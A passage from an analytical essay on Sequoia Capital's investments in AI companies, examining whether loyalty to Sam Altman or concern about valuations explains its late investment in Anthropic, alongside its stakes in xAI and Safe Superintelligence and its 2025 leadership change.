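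Altman's repeated appearances at Sequoia's events are even weaker evidence. Clark and Brown reported in The Information that the firm held a private AI summit for about 100 people in March 2023, where Lin and Altman did a question-and-answer session. The guests also included Microsoft's chief technology officer and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which Sequoia then had no stake. Sequoia was inviting the most important people in AI, so it would have invited Altman even without their earlier ties.

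The firm also pursues founders it has no history with. It turned down the AI chip startup Etched in 2023, when the founders were still Harvard students. When Etched later raised a much larger round, Sequoia courted the founders with what The Information called an "all-out charm offensive". Pat Grady, who now leads Sequoia with Lin, flew with one of the founders, and Lin took a delegation of partners to see the company's chip designs.

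### Stakes in xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Sequoia first invested in a direct rival of OpenAI in May 2024, when it joined a $6 billion round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The round valued xAI at $24 billion, and Sequoia contributed only a small part, according to Newcomer and Renbarger (2024) in *Sequoia's Elon Play*, though they could not establish the amount. Musk was suing OpenAI and Altman at the time, so Sequoia was funding Altman's opponent in court as well as a competitor. It invested again when xAI raised another $6 billion that December.

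Sequoia probably saw xAI more as a bet on Musk than against OpenAI. Its ties to him are older than its ties to Altman. Michael Moritz was an early investor in X.com, the Musk company that became part of PayPal, where Roelof Botha also worked. Sequoia first bought shares in SpaceX in 2019. In 2022 it put $800 million into Musk's purchase of Twitter, now called X, and co-led a $675 million round for his tunnelling firm, the Boring Company. The Information reported that partner Shaun Maguire's friendship with Musk helped Sequoia get into sought-after rounds at SpaceX and X. Musk had also promised X's investors a combined quarter of xAI, so Sequoia stood to own some of the company even without joining xAI's round.

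Newcomer and Renbarger argued that Musk rewards investors who help him when he needs them. On this view, the Twitter investment was an expensive favour that would get Sequoia into better deals later. By May 2024 another shareholder, Fidelity, had cut its valuation of its Twitter stake by 71.5%. But the roughly $800 million Sequoia had invested in SpaceX was probably worth more than $2.5 billion, so its investments in Musk's companies were doing well overall. If Sequoia is loyal to Musk so that it can invest in his next company, it may have supported Altman in 2023 for the same reason.

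In September 2024 Sequoia joined a $1 billion round for Safe Superintelligence, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had founded the company a few months earlier. Sequoia's share of the round is not public, and the firm has not announced any later investment in the company.

Sutskever was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, though he changed his mind within days and called for Altman's return. A firm acting out of personal loyalty to Altman might have hesitated to fund Sutskever less than a year later. But Safe Superintelligence had no product and planned to do only research for some time, so it took no customers from OpenAI.

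### Why Anthropic was a harder test

Neither of these explanations applies to Anthropic. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it sells AI models to many of the same customers as OpenAI. Sequoia did not have a long history with Anthropic's founders, as it did with Musk.

In 2020 Sequoia gave up its investment in Finix, a payments startup, because Finix competed with Stripe, another company it had backed. Sequoia returned its shares and let Finix keep the $21 million it had just invested. Loyalty to Stripe's founders may have played a part, but Sequoia also had a financial motive, because its stake in Stripe was worth far more than $21 million and depended on the founders' trust. If Sequoia had applied the same rule to OpenAI, it would not have invested in Anthropic.

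Sequoia agreed to invest in Anthropic in January 2026. The $30 billion round closed in February and valued Anthropic at $380 billion. In May Sequoia's partners discussed putting in another $1 billion and settled on $2.5 billion, according to 钛媒体's *红杉资本据悉完成一轮100亿美元募资*, a Chinese technology news item. With that investment, Sequoia co-led a round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. In November 钛媒体's *Anthropic获老股东加码* reported that Sequoia was among several existing shareholders planning to buy more shares when Anthropic went public. The number of shares Sequoia received is not public.

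*造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, puts Sequoia's total investment before the listing at $3 billion and its stake at about 1%. These figures are inconsistent. If Sequoia invested $500 million at a $380 billion valuation and $2.5 billion at $965 billion, it bought about 0.13% and then 0.26%, or roughly 0.4% in total. Even if it had invested the full $3 billion at the February valuation, it would have bought only 0.8%. Either Sequoia invested more than people familiar with the deal said, or its stake is closer to 0.4%.

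Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). At that valuation, a 0.4% stake would have been worth about $6 billion, not counting any shares bought in the listing.

By 2026, however, backing both OpenAI and Anthropic had become common. Bloomberg Law said startup investors used to consider this taboo. According to PoweredByAI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026), at least a dozen of OpenAI's direct investors, including Founders Fund and Iconiq, joined Anthropic's February round. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas had earlier compared the approach to buying an index fund, which holds a little of every company in a market.

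The size of the rounds made it easier for Sequoia to justify investing in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A person familiar with Sequoia told The Decoder that Anthropic's round had grown so large that it was no longer a traditional venture investment. The person presumably meant that it was more like buying shares in a listed company, whose shareholders aren't expected to avoid its competitors. Sequoia was therefore only as loyal to OpenAI as many of the company's other investors were.

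### Whether OpenAI cut off Sequoia's information

Startups object to investors backing a competitor mainly because those investors often have information rights, which give them agreed access to a company's confidential figures and plans. A partner who sees one company's product plans could pass them to the other, or unintentionally use them when giving advice.

Musk had alleged that OpenAI made its investors promise not to back xAI. In a sworn declaration in Musk's lawsuit, Altman called this false (Foretek, 2025, *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*). The declaration also addressed the October 2024 funding round, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous online dossier on the case. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had warned certain investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose this access if they made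 "non-passive investments" in competitors.

A passive investor supplies money and has little further involvement. An investment is usually non-passive if it also gives the investor influence over the company or inside knowledge of it, for instance through a board seat, a right to attend board meetings or a right to receive company information. The exact boundary would depend on OpenAI's agreements with its investors, which are private.

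Neither OpenAI nor Sequoia has said whether Sequoia had such access or, if it did, whether that access ended. Sequoia declined to comment to reporters on its Anthropic investment. Its small part of xAI's round could easily have counted as a passive investment, and so could its first purchase of Anthropic shares. Sequoia probably has no seat on Anthropic's board, since 金融界 names Spark Capital as the only venture firm known to have one.

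The May 2026 purchase is harder to describe as passive. Investors who lead a round normally examine a company's finances beforehand and often ask for regular figures afterwards. If OpenAI enforced its policy, it most likely did so then. The question matters less now that Anthropic is listed and has to publish its accounts, because an ordinary shareholder no longer needs private access to follow the business.

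Sequoia was among the reported investors in the round that OpenAI opened in the autumn of 2026, so OpenAI did not exclude it altogether. Sequoia must have known about the policy, at the latest from press coverage of Altman's declaration, and it bought the Anthropic shares anyway. It either expected to keep its access to OpenAI's information or thought investing in Anthropic was worth losing that access.

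### The change of leadership

Sequoia invested in Anthropic about three months after Lin and Grady replaced Botha as its leaders in November 2025. Botha had led the firm alone since 2022. He took an advisory role and kept his seats on startups' boards, Fortune (2025) reported. The change in leadership may explain the investment better than any decline in Sequoia's regard for Altman.

Botha had avoided investing in Anthropic and warned against concentrating venture capital in a few highly valued startups, according to The Decoder. eWeek's *Sequoia Joins AI Investment in Anthropic* quotes him: "Throwing more money into Silicon Valley doesn’t yield more great companies." Shopifreaks' *Sequoia Capital chases AI deals at valuations it once rejected* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Information, reports that he doubted the prices of companies building AI models and that Sequoia had turned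 down a stake in Anthropic when the price was far lower.

It is unclear whether Botha personally blocked that deal. Under Sequoia's unanimity rule, any one partner could have done so. Many other firms also refused. Venky Ganesan of Menlo Ventures, which first backed Anthropic in 2023, told an interviewer that almost nobody had wanted to invest. The mistake was expensive, since Spark's $75 million investment from 2023 was worth $7 billion by October 2026.

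Concern about price seems to explain Sequoia's long absence from Anthropic better than loyalty to Altman does. Under Botha, Sequoia funded two of OpenAI's rivals, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. It took part in several OpenAI rounds, but Shopifreaks reports that it also passed up chances to add to its early stake. A firm trying to please Altman would have had little reason to do that, whereas one that thought AI shares were too expensive would have had reason to turn down both OpenAI and Anthropic. There is some support for the view that Botha's worries about price were an excuse, because Sequoia bought into xAI at $24 billion and into Safe Superintelligence when it had no product, so his caution was evidently not absolute.

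Some of Botha's colleagues apparently thought he had been too cautious. *Sequoia's Unexpected Steward Shakeup* (Newcomer, Dotan and Renbarger, 2025) lists three theories about his removal: his brusque management style, his failure to invest more heavily in AI, particularly OpenAI, and his tolerance of Maguire's inflammatory political posts. Eric Newcomer thought the management style mattered most and the caution about AI mattered somewhat. The firm's results also gave the new leaders a reason to change course. Its main fund returned about 7.1% a year from April 2022 to May 2026, less than the S&P 500 index of large American companies, according to a limited partner's records that The Information obtained.

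Another Sequoia partner, David Cahn, shared Botha's doubts. In June 2024 he published an essay, *AI's $600B Question*, on whether the AI industry could earn back what it was spending. Cahn started from Nvidia's forecast sales of AI chips, about $150 billion a year. He doubled this to cover the other costs of data centres, such as buildings and power, and doubled it again so that the companies using the computing could earn a 50% gross margin. That came to $600 billion of revenue, while OpenAI, well ahead of every other AI startup, was making about $3.4 billion a year. Cahn was writing about the whole industry, and OpenAI could do well even if others lost money. Sequoia bought more OpenAI shares within months. The figures have since improved. Altman said OpenAI would end 2025 with annualised revenue of $20 billion, nearly six times the figure in Cahn's essay. Anthropic made $1.72 for every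 dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from 68 cents a year earlier, though a 50% gross margin would require $2. But spending on chips and data centres has also grown enormously, so the revenue needed to justify it is now well above $600 billion. Dominguez (2026), in *Anthropic’s $437.4B Commitments*, puts businesses' spending on AI at only $177 billion, not counting spending by consumers.

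Grady is much more optimistic than Cahn was. In September 2026 he told a university's investment committee that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across most kinds of work, had already arrived. He dated its arrival to November 2025 and credited two Anthropic products, Claude Code and Opus 4.5 (Beliūnas, 2026, *Sequoia's Private AI Briefing*). By the time of the talk, Sequoia had announced about 20 AI investments since Botha's departure.

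Anthropic had also become a much stronger business by the time Lin and Grady took over. It was reporting revenue of around $10 billion and preparing to go public, so Botha might eventually have changed his mind too.

Lin and Grady took Sequoia into Anthropic within three months of becoming its leaders, and then invested two and a half times as much in May as the partners had first discussed. Both are among the partners responsible for the OpenAI investment, and Lin had publicly offered to fund whatever Altman did next. If loyalty to Altman had been keeping Sequoia out of Anthropic, the change of leaders should have made an investment less likely.
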